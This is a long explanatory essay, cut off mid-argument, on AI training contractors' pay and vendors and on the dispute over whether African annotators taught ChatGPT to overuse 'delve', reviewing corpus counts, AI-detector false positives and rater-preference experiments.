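Several lawsuits argue that contractors of this kind are really employees. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes one filed in California on 20 May 2025 against Surge AI, the company behind the platform DataAnnotation. It names Meta and OpenAI as Surge's clients. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case and an earlier one like it, explains that California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual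 business, and that the person independently practices the same trade. Surge would probably struggle to prove the second, since it sells annotation.

A suit filed in Texas on 8 May 2026 makes a similar claim against Mercor, a vendor that supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The suit covers more than 30,000 workers, according to *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026).

Many of Mercor's contractors have earned about as much as Google's raters, although the company is known for high pay. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project called Musen, which had employed thousands of people at $21 an hour, and then offered them places on a new one, Nova, at $16 (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*).

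### Why developers wanted specialists

Almost anyone who reads English well can rank simple stories, but few people can tell whether a legal brief would succeed in court. Raters who can't tell will tend to prefer whichever brief sounds more convincing, and a model trained on their choices learns to sound convincing.

A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, carried in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that the industry was worried because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model learn from its mistakes. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began spending billions of dollars on professionals who could write down what a good one looks like.

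The feature follows a contractor it calls Katya, a former journalist who joined Mercor after losing her content marketing job as AI took over the work. On her first project, hundreds of people made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it.

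Mercor's *Litigation Expert* describes work for litigators that an ordinary rater could hardly do. The litigators draft motions, check whether a citation supports the claim attached to it, and flag answers that state the law correctly but would still lose the case. These projects have paid $100 to $150 an hour.

As models improve, it also becomes harder to find useful things to teach them. One linguist told The Information that he used to come up with three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do, but managed only one or two with GPT-5 (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*).

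The number of specialists is uncertain. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, but this is the company's own figure and may include people on $16 projects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform. Experts also do not always get expert work. One employer recruited people for their knowledge of particular fields, then gave nearly all of them the same tasks as everyone else, according to a biologist with a doctorate who worked there and spoke to the union's researchers.

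### What specialists earn at home and abroad

In October 2026, according to PYMNTS, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The work may last only a few days.

A broader picture comes from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, in which a job board compares the rates that different platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026 the median rates for specialists differed greatly from one platform to another:

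| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Location explains some of the gap in advertised pay. In the site's combined category of law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Welo Data $12, a gap of 25 times. Among roles open to US residents, the lowest median was $24, which halves the gap to 12.5 times. Pay therefore varies widely between platforms even when they recruit in the same country, perhaps because some seek senior surgeons and others accept nursing students.

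Vendors also hire specialists abroad, sometimes at American rates. Mercor offers $80 to $90 an hour for a mineral exploration geophysicist in most countries, according to AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* lists 16 eligible countries, including the United States, Brazil, Romania and Ukraine, but none in Africa or Asia. It gives only a maximum rate, so Sovrano AI could pay a Brazilian less than an American.

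Mercor started by finding work for Indian programmers. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, reports that Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for a developer and that Mercor kept about 30%. That left about $350 a week, or $8.75 an hour over 40 hours. The developers were building software for start-ups, not annotating, so the comparison with today's $120 is loose, but it gives some idea of how cheaply American companies could hire skilled people in India.

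Most listings still restrict applicants by country. On 5 December 2026, only 18% of the 4,968 roles on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* were open worldwide. A Kenyan doctor qualified to grade medical answers may therefore be unable to apply.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay around $15 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta.

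Scale also worked for Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2025) describes concern that Meta might learn about its rivals' plans, and cites a Reuters report that Google intended to stop working with Scale. OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale. *How Meta’s Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a flurry of deals as Meta's competitors moved to other data companies.

OpenAI said it had started using Scale less before Scale's deal with Meta. According to ForkLog's *OpenAI Ends Partnership with Scale AI Following Meta Deal*, a representative said that over the previous six to 12 months OpenAI had found that Scale lacked the expertise OpenAI's more advanced models required. Mercor was one of its new suppliers. The explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it avoids accusing Meta, but it fits the wider move towards specialists.

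TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reports that Meta also continued to use Surge and Mercor, and that Scale cut 200 jobs from its data-labelling business that July. Meta paused its work with Mercor in 2026 after a data breach there exposed contractors' information, according to teiss.

These changes probably gave OpenAI's newer models a different set of annotators. Scale had drawn on low-paid workers in many countries, whereas TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes Mercor as one of the first vendors to recruit highly skilled Americans and pay them large sums. But OpenAI has not said how many people it used from either vendor or where they lived. Scale also had American contractors on Outlier, and Mercor also recruits abroad, so we can infer little about the annotators' English from the vendor alone.

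### Rubrics, automatic checks and AI feedback

The lists of criteria that Katya and her colleagues wrote are called rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord. A lawyer might write this rubric:

- 4 points for telling the tenant to look up the state's deadline for returning deposits
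- 3 points for advising a written request for a list of deductions
- 2 points for mentioning small claims court
- minus 5 points for citing a law that does not exist

The chatbot being trained then produces many answers, and another AI model scores each one against the list. An answer that covers the deadline and small claims court scores 6 out of 9, but only 1 if it also invents a law. Training uses these scores in place of a reward model's.

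The rubric can be cheaper than it looks because the developer can keep using it indefinitely to score answers. If the lawyer takes three hours at $150 an hour, the rubric costs $450 in wages. The same money would pay a $15-an-hour rater for 30 hours, enough for 360 ratings at five minutes each.

The lawyer affects what the answer covers but has little effect on its wording. The rubric lists small claims court because the lawyer knows American law, but a chatbot could earn those two points in Nigerian or Philippine English. The lawyer would have more effect on the wording if the rubric had a line about tone, or if the developer also trained the chatbot to imitate the lawyer's ideal answer. Mercor's litigators write reference answers for grading a model's attempts, and a reference answer used only for grading passes on much less of its author's style than one the model is trained to imitate.

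Tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes tests or solving a sum, leave even less room for an annotator's taste. People may still write the problems and build the environments, the practice software in which a model attempts them. Their English could affect the instructions the model reads, but the reward depends on whether the result is correct.

In AI feedback, a model replaces the person who compares two answers. Anthropic published an early version in 2022, called Constitutional AI. A model read two answers and chose the one that better followed a written principle, such as being less harmful. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements about which answers were more helpful. People still wrote the principles, but thousands of comparisons no longer needed an annotator. Some supposedly human data also comes from AI models, as with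 the Kenyan who let ChatGPT do his scoring.

### How old preferences could outlast the people who had them

A model that judges answers often gets its standards from earlier human labels. Suppose annotators in 2022 liked answers that ended with an offer of further help, and the chatbot trained on their choices picked up the habit. In 2024 its developer uses that chatbot to compare draft answers for the next model, and it rates those with the same ending higher. It may also write sample answers for the new model to imitate. By 2026 the habit could have lasted through two generations of models, even if every current annotator finds it irritating.

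Automatic checks would do little to remove the habit of ending with a friendly line, because a correct answer to a maths problem earns the same reward with or without one. A developer who noticed the habit could add a penalty for it to a rubric, and it might then disappear quickly.

Comparing a 2026 chatbot's English with that of its 2026 annotators could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about who shaped it. The chatbot may still show the influence of annotators from 2022 who never worked on it, while a new team of American lawyers may barely affect its vocabulary. How often this happens is unclear, because developers rarely publish which earlier models they used to produce or judge training data.

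They do not publish the current mix of feedback either. In its profile of Surge AI, Contrary Research concludes that the role of human data work has changed at each stage but never disappeared. Job adverts support this, but they cannot show how much each kind of work influences a model. One advert may recruit a single lawyer to write a rubric that is used to score a million answers, while another may recruit 100 raters who produce a few thousand labels.

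People still judge tone. A few days after Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another, scoring a chatbot's real conversations with users on how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

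## The word "delve" and Nigerian English

The best-known claim that annotators' English shows in a chatbot concerns the verb "delve". On 7 April 2024 Paul Graham, an investor and co-founder of the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote on X that an unsolicited email proposing a project had used the word, which he called "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". Many Nigerians objected that "delve" was ordinary English in their country. On 16 April the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that African annotators had taught ChatGPT the word, in which case both sides could be right.

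### Graham and the Nigerians

Graham's post got more than 17 million views, according to Ugwuanyi, a linguist whose *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) examines the dispute. TheCable (2024) collected many of the replies. One person called "delve" normal parlance in Nigeria. Another said that most Nigerians learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. The novelist Elnathan John called the post "dangerous and colonial". John wrote that teachers had flogged many Nigerians for speaking their own languages at school, and that people in the West doubted their knowledge when they travelled there.

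Graham's argument changed as the replies came in. According to Pulse's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT*, someone explained that Nigerians often use the word when they address a formal gathering. Graham answered that this was the problem, since formal language in emails and essays is usually a mistake. That may be good advice on style, but in giving it he conceded that a person could have written the email.

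The replies are good evidence that many Nigerians find "delve" unremarkable, but much weaker evidence that Nigerians use it more than other people. Plenty of Americans would also call it an ordinary word if someone told them it was not.

### Hern's argument, link by link

Hern's column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, appeared on 16 April. The central passage, which Ugwuanyi quotes, concludes that ChatGPT "writes slightly like an African". The argument for this has five steps, and in April 2024 some had much more support than others.

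1. ChatGPT uses "delve" far more than people do. This had good evidence. Researchers had noticed the word multiplying in scientific abstracts, and OpenAI had acknowledged on 8 April that its model overused certain words.

2. Nigerians use "delve" much more than people in England or the United States, at least in business. Hern's passage states this without a figure. The replies to Graham supported it only loosely.

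3. Nigerians helped to train ChatGPT. Scale AI had Nigerian workers until March 2024, but nobody had shown that they worked on ChatGPT. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's annotators listed no Nigerians.

4. Those workers wrote answers containing "delve", or preferred answers that contained it. There was no direct evidence for this at all.

5. Training turned their usage into a habit. This is how training is supposed to work, so the step is plausible, but nobody had observed it happening with this word.

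Hern's argument has a gap between its second and third steps, which the word "African" obscures. The people who said that "delve" was normal were mostly Nigerians, but the African annotators whom reporters had firmly connected to OpenAI were Kenyans, and their documented work was safety labelling, not writing or ranking answers. The argument holds only if Nigerians trained ChatGPT or if the Kenyans who did so write like Nigerians.

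The account also changed in retelling. Hern wrote that workers supplied examples of good answers. Two days later the programmer Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, wrote that they voted on the model's answers instead, and called the idea "a pretty solid theory". The difference matters because only someone who writes examples can introduce a new word. An essay quoted by ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, leaves out the annotators and claims that chatbots learned the word from the Nigerian part of the web.

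Hern called it "the final indignity" that Africans will sound like chatbots if chatbots sound African. Ugwuanyi takes the phrase to mean that sounding African is undesirable. That seems harsh, because Hern's phrase reads more naturally as a complaint on behalf of people who did the work for low pay and then had to prove they were not machines.

### How much ChatGPT overused the word

The most careful measurements come from Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, for words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the steepest rise, they set aside words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 whose rise they could not explain.

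A word can become fashionable without any help from a chatbot, so they also needed to know what ChatGPT itself would write. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in the machine's versions than in the originals:

- delve, delves, delved, delving
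- underscore, underscores, underscoring
- showcases, showcasing, surpasses, surpassing
- intricate, intricacies, comprehending, emphasizing
- advancements, aligns, boasts, garnered, groundbreaking, realm

Some of the rates per million words were:

| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183 | 23 |
| delve | 0.58 | 8.50 | 19 | 18 |
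| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60 | 1,049 |

In 2020 a reader of PubMed abstracts would have met "delves" about once in five million words. GPT-3.5 used it about once in 5,500.

Ugwuanyi argues that critics singled out "delve" for ideological reasons, since it came only ninth in one list of ChatGPT's favourite words and thirty-sixth in another. But they may have picked it because its use had risen so sharply. "Delves" rose nearly 70-fold in PubMed, more than any of the other 20 words, and people on social media were already discussing such rises in the week before Graham's post.

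The last column of the table is hard to explain by one region's vocabulary. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, used "delves" an eighth as often as GPT-3.5 but "underscores" 17 times as often. Even if Nigerian annotators caused GPT-3.5's use of "delves", that would not explain GPT-4o-mini's use of "underscores". A new group of annotators might have had different tastes, or OpenAI might have discouraged "delves" after the publicity. Juzek and Ward also warn that their method could have produced some of the difference. For example, they told GPT-4o-mini to act as a world-leading scientist, although a spot check of GPT-4o with a plainer instruction gave much the same result.

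The 21 words also lack the usual marks of Nigerian English. The Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* gives "whilst", "amongst" and "kindly" as words a Nigerian might use where an American would write "while", "among" and "please". Annotators who taught ChatGPT "delve" by example would presumably have taught it some of these too. Their absence is only a hint that this didn't happen, because a method that looks for the steepest rises could miss a modest increase in a common word.

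### Do Nigerians use "delve" more?

Juzek and Ward checked Hern's second step against the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries. They found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that Nigerian English explains the whole list, because a variety that favoured all 21 words should have stood out. It is much weaker evidence about "delve", because most of the collections contain only about a million words. In a large collection of mainly news text that the researchers also examined, "delves" occurs 0.79 times per million words. At that rate, a million-word collection has a 45% chance of containing no "delves". If Nigerians used it three times as often, the chance would still be 9%. Adding the four forms of "delve" together would have given a better test than charting each separately.

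Ugwuanyi used a much larger source, the News on the Web corpus. "Delve into" stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India had some of the highest rates, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top.

Ugwuanyi concludes that the corpus evidence does not support Hern. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigerians could use "delve" much less than Malaysians and still use it more than people in either country. News is also a different kind of writing from business English. The corpus runs from 2010 to the present, so some of the national differences may reflect where journalists have started using ChatGPT.

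That last problem affects any recent collection, including recordings of speech. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* describes a study of more than 360,000 YouTube videos and 771,000 podcast episodes. The study found that "delve" and other words that ChatGPT uses often surged in the 18 months after the chatbot's release, even in spontaneous conversation. A fair comparison of countries therefore needs text from before November 2022.

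The only published count that favours Hern is in Chooi (2026), *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words containing "delve" in the written part of the Nigerian collection and in a sample of American English. The Nigerian text had 5 such pairs out of 400,782 and the American sample had 22 out of 7,004,385, so the Nigerian rate was about four times the American one.

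Five is a very small number, and it probably overstates how often anyone used the word. In the sentence "We delve into the data", both "We delve" and "delve into" count as pairs, so one use appears twice. The five Nigerian pairs may come from only three uses, and the 22 American ones from 11. Chooi gives no margins of error, but a standard calculation for rare events (the Poisson distribution) produces these:

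| | Nigeria, per million | United States, per million | Nigeria ÷ United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every pair as a separate use | 12.5 (4.1 to 29) | 3.1 (2.0 to 4.8) | 4.0 (1.2 to 11) |
| Assuming 3 and 11 actual uses | 7.5 (1.5 to 22) | 1.6 (0.8 to 2.8) | 4.8 (0.9 to 18) |

The brackets give 95% ranges. In the second row, which is more realistic, the range runs from Nigerians using "delve" slightly less often than Americans to using it 18 times as often. Even this range is optimistic, because it assumes that the uses are independent. If one Nigerian essayist was fond of the word, all three Nigerian uses could be from the same essay.

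Chooi acknowledges that the two collections also contain different kinds of writing. "Delve" is more common in essays than in short stories, so a collection with more essays would contain more uses of the word wherever its writers came from. This may be why Chooi found a difference and Juzek and Ward did not. Both studies used the International Corpus of English, but Juzek and Ward compared its national collections with one another, while Chooi compared the Nigerian collection with a separate American corpus.

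The fourfold difference, if real, would still be too small to explain ChatGPT's use of "delve" on its own. GPT-3.5 used "delve", "delves" and "delved" about 209 times per million words in its abstracts, which is 17 times the Nigerian rate even if every pair is a separate use. Training would have to have greatly exaggerated a preference that came from annotators. That can happen, but then the original preference could have been slight, and a slight preference for "delve" could come from almost anywhere.

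### The same word in Llama

Chooi also counted "delve" in text from Meta's Llama models, as part of a larger study of their style. Chooi thinks Nigerians probably helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, which Meta released four months after Scale AI shut Nigerians out of Remotasks.

| Model | Pairs containing "delve" | All pairs | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 4 |
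| Llama 2, chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 12 | 243,718 | 49 |

Llama 2's chat model used "delve" less than Llama 3.1's, 7 times against 12, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Nigerian annotators were the cause. The rate did rise more during Llama 2's post-training (eightfold) than during Llama 3.1's (sixfold), which could support the theory, but the eightfold figure depends on a single pair in the base model's output. One more pair would have halved it. Chooi sensibly draws no conclusion about "delve" from these numbers.

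The gap between 7 and 12 could easily be chance. The rise from base model to chat model is less likely to be chance, because it is large and happened in both generations. It suggests that something in post-training encourages "delve" whether or not Nigerians take part. Llama 3.1 may have learned this from text written by an older chatbot, in which case the absence of Nigerian annotators would prove little.

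The rise also counts against the theory that chatbots picked up "delve" from Nigerian websites. Base models are already trained on web text, and these two used the word at rates not far from the American sample's. Juzek and Ward reached a similar view from word frequencies. "Delves" occurs 3.2 times per million words in abstracts on the preprint site arXiv and 0.5 times on Wikipedia, so GPT-3.5 was not simply reproducing the word's frequency in such text.

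### What a Kenyan school teaches

In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer Olang accepts that Kenyan writing and ChatGPT's are alike but does not attribute the likeness to annotators. A client had sent back one of Olang's proposals because it sounded a little like ChatGPT, and asked for "a more human touch". Olang answers that ChatGPT writes like millions of people who went through Kenyan schools.

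Olang learned this English for the exam at the end of primary school. Pupils had 40 minutes to write a composition, marked out of 40, and the result could decide which secondary school they went to. Teachers told them to open with a proverb and, ideally, return to it at the end. Each paragraph needed a strong topic sentence and a phrase linking it to the next. Pupils filled exercise books with "wow words", so that their characters could stride purposefully or amble nonchalantly instead of walking. The best essays of earlier years served as models.

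Olang traces this style to the British Empire. Colonial administrators and missionaries brought a formal English based on the Bible, Shakespeare and the law, and after independence it remained the language of universities and good jobs. Chatbots also learn from large amounts of formal text, including old books, legal documents and academic papers. On this account, a Kenyan graduate and a chatbot write alike because both learned from the same tradition of formal English.

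Nigerians gave similar explanations in 2024. According to BusinessDay, CNN editor Stephanie Busari told her followers that people who learn English as a second language tend to speak it more formally, and that people in Britain had made fun of her big words. Another person replied to Graham that people from countries where English was not the spoken language often use "written-first" words, which they read before they heard them.

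Unlike Hern's account, Olang's explains the linking phrases and tidy paragraphs as well as the vocabulary, and it applies to Kenya as readily as to Nigeria. It also predicts that the resemblance would exist even if every annotator lived in the United States.

Olang's account explains the overuse less well. Base models were also trained on those old books, yet they used "delve" sparingly. If chatbots had only inherited a formal style, they should use the word about as often as formal human writing does, but GPT-3.5 used it far more often in scientific abstracts, which are already very formal. The account also doesn't explain why "delves" faded and "underscores" took over between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, since the influences it cites, Kenyan schooling and the British Empire, did not change in that time.

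So something in post-training must have made one part of the formal style much stronger. Annotators with a schooling like Olang's could have caused this by preferring answers that would have earned 38 out of 40. But many American teachers also like a strong topic sentence. To tell whether African schooling made a difference, researchers would need to know whether African annotators choose such answers more often than American annotators do.

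### When a person is mistaken for a chatbot

Graham's rule can fail badly for Nigerians even if ChatGPT does overuse "delve". Suppose a chatbot writes one in ten unsolicited emails from Americans and Nigerians alike, and uses "delve" 25 times as often as Americans do. (GPT-4o-mini's abstracts used the word's four forms about 25 times as often as human-written abstracts in PubMed.) The chatbot would then have written about 73% of the American emails containing the word. If Nigerians use "delve" four times as often as Americans, as Chooi's uncertain figure suggests, the chatbot would have written only about 41% of the Nigerian emails containing it, so an investor who discarded them all would discard mostly human work.

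Graham has since found another sign of AI writing in founders' emails, a "hard-hitting journalistic style" that he complains about in The Decoder's *Y Combinator founder Paul Graham says AI-written founder emails feel like being lied to*.

Schools and publishers often rely on detection software instead. During the 2024 dispute, the journalist Ruona Meyer said that her brother, a postgraduate, had written a paragraph in front of his class and a detector had still flagged it as likely ChatGPT. Farida Adamu said she had watered down the writing in her thesis so that a detector would stop flagging it. BusinessDay reported both complaints without checking them.

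People often cite a test of seven detectors to support such complaints. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays non-native speakers wrote for an English exam, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

That result may not apply to Nigerians, because detectors seem to have flagged the exam essays for their limited vocabulary. It made the next word easy to predict, and many detectors treat predictable text as machine-made. When the researchers had ChatGPT replace the plain words with more sophisticated ones, the detectors flagged far fewer essays. A Nigerian who writes "delve" and "burgeoning" might therefore be flagged less often than the exam candidates. But a detector might also react to other features, such as the even sentences and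 regular structure that Olang learned at school.

A newer and much larger test suggests that the answer depends heavily on the detector. For *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), the researchers collected 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, along with professionally edited versions, from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. They ran 13 detectors on the documents from 2018 to 2022, before or around ChatGPT's launch, so nearly every document they flagged as AI-written would be a false positive.

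The detector Binoculars flagged almost none of the originals, while Log-rank flagged all of them. A detector that flags everything is useless, but it is not biased against any group. Park and colleagues had no comparable set of papers by native speakers, so they could not show whose papers are flagged more often.

The edited versions are more revealing because only the English changed, while the author and content stayed the same. Editing raised the false alarm rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A student who pays someone to polish an essay may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged at a university that uses Fast-DetectGPT, and less likely at one that uses MAGE.

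Detectors can also do well. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments with no false alarms. But a detector that does well on one kind of text may do worse on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set the open version of the Pangram detector to flag 1% of human text on standard benchmarks. At that setting, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only control web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The researchers counted any AI text on these pages as a false alarm, so the true false-alarm rates would be somewhat lower.

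None of these tests separates out Nigerian or Kenyan writing in its main results. Chooi proposes running detectors on collections of different national Englishes. The Nigerian collection dates from 2014, before ChatGPT existed, so if a detector flagged it more often than a matching American collection, the extra flags would be false positives that ChatGPT use could not explain.

Meanwhile, individual writers come under suspicion of using AI. In 2026, agents for the Nigerian novelist Jerry Falade withdrew his crime novel, which had reportedly attracted an offer of more than $2 million, saying they could no longer verify how it had developed. Falade denies using AI and blames racial bias, according to The Pan African Review.

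The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza had a better outcome. He won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter", a story about a family during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had classed all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from someone else's poem. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the organisers interviewed Kundizeza and examined the metadata of his drafts. On 11 November they announced that the award stands.

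The prize will now require publishers and shortlisted writers to declare any use of AI. A declaration would hardly have helped Kundizeza, who had denied using AI from the start and needed the drafts as evidence.

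## Experiments on which words raters prefer

The argument over "delve" depends on annotators favouring answers because of the words in them, which nobody had observed. Juzek and Ward, whose word counts gave little support to the Nigerian explanation, tried to reproduce this effect. They paid people to choose between two texts, as annotators do, one of which contained more of the words that chatbots overuse. A group in India disliked abstracts that opened with "delve". A larger group, mostly in Africa, had a very slight preference for abstracts full of other chatbot words. Neither experiment included anyone in Britain or the United States, so neither can show that the preference is regional.

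### Llama 2 before and after post-training

Before recruiting anyone, Juzek and Ward tried to find which stage of training introduces the words. They could not query ChatGPT as they needed to, so they used Llama 2, which Meta released as both a base model and a chat model. The two have the same architecture, so any difference between them probably comes from post-training.

They gave both models the human-written abstracts they had used for their word counts, then ChatGPT's rewrites of them. For each set they measured entropy per word, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next words rather than concentrating it on a few.

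| | Human abstracts | ChatGPT's abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2, chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |

Post-training made Llama 2's predictions more certain on both kinds of text, so the fall in entropy from one row to the next means little on its own. Comparing the columns is more useful. Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable for the base model, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable for the chat model. Entropy fell by 35% on the human abstracts and by 46% on ChatGPT's, so something in Meta's post-training had moved Llama towards the way OpenAI's chatbot writes.

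Juzek and Ward say they cannot rule out that raters may have been responding to more regular sentences or structure in ChatGPT's abstracts, rather than to the words. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of preference labels from that of the example answers Meta used in the same period of training.

### 201 people in India

Little is publicly known about who real annotators are, so Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific and paid them an average of $15 an hour. Participants compared pairs of short PubMed abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten. One version had to contain at least three of the 21 overused words, and the other could contain none of them, nor any of 21 other words suspected of overuse. Each participant judged five of these pairs and ten pairs in which neither version had the words, and completed a few checks on attention and English. After discarding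 careless work, Juzek and Ward had 607 ratings of the pairs that differed in overused words, about 20 for each pair.

Overall, raters chose the plain versions slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). While preparing the abstracts, Juzek and Ward had noticed that ChatGPT kept putting "delve" in the first sentence. They had limited such pairs to 15 of the 30, and they analysed them separately. In those 15, raters chose the plain version about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other 15, they chose the version with the chatbot words about 52% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

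Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had heard the jokes about "delve" and took the word as a sign of ChatGPT. If so, the experiment came too late to show much about the annotators of 2022, who had no reason to distrust the word. It does suggest how a chatbot could come to use a word less, because annotators who have learned to dislike the word will mark down answers that contain it.

The abstracts were also a problem, because Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT include words that did not always fit. If a paper is not about outperforming anything, an abstract with "surpasses" in it will be worse than one without, and a sensible reader will reject it whatever they think of the word.

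### Pairs built from Llama's own habits

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, dealt with the awkward abstracts by letting a model generate the wording. To find out which words it would use, they first cut nearly 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half. They then had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 write the second halves, the base model and Instruct, which is Meta's name for the version after post-training. Each produced more than two million words.

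Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the scientists who wrote the real second halves. "Nuanced" rose most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Some of the other words near the top, such as "radar" and "theanine", probably reflect the subjects of a few abstracts.

Each word then received a score, which is its percentage increase from base to Instruct divided by 1,000:

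score of a word = (rate in Instruct − rate in base) ÷ rate in base × 100 ÷ 1,000

A word that doubles in frequency has risen by 100% and scores 0.1. "Reliance" rose from 1.2 to 40.1 uses per million, or about 3,200%, so it scores 3.2. "Necessitate" scores about 1.5. The score of a whole text is the sum of the scores of its words. Take two invented sentences:

- Staff shortages necessitate a reliance on volunteers.
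- Staff shortages mean that clinics depend on volunteers.

If all the other words score zero, the first sentence scores 4.7 and the second scores nothing.

To make the pairs, Juzek and Ward reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They dropped abstracts that were too long or too short, and any that contained one of the 21 words from their earlier work, including "delve", because readers had become wary of those words. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring remaining abstracts from each set and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The word-heavy versions averaged 7.2 and the plain ones 1.7, at almost the same length.

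The score gives very large weights to words that the base model hardly ever used. "Nuanced" alone adds 8.3, more than the average word-heavy abstract scores in total, and that figure depends on the base model having used the word only about once in the whole collection. Two or three more uses would have made it much smaller.

### A preference of 52.4%

Juzek and Ward recruited raters from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, because technology companies often recruit there. They accepted people from 29 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines but not India. Of the 400 who took part, 90% were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. Each judged 20 of the pairs, plus five checks, again for about $15 an hour.

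Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants: 158 who failed attention checks, 18 who went too fast and 11 who stopped early. That left 213 people and 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

Participants preferred the version with more of the words Llama had picked up in post-training 52.4% of the time. If they had chosen at random, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test. Juzek and Ward conclude that participants systematically preferred these words.

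That test assumes that each of the 4,039 ratings came from a different person judging a different pair, but each person judged about 19 pairs, and about 135 people judged each pair. If one word-heavy abstract were better written, raters would keep choosing it for reasons unrelated to its vocabulary. Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, a kind of regression that accounts for differences between people and between pairs. It estimated the preference at 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

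But that z-score measures the distance from zero, and a preference of zero would mean that nobody ever chose the word-heavy version. Raters with no preference would be at 0.5. The published figures are enough to redo the test:

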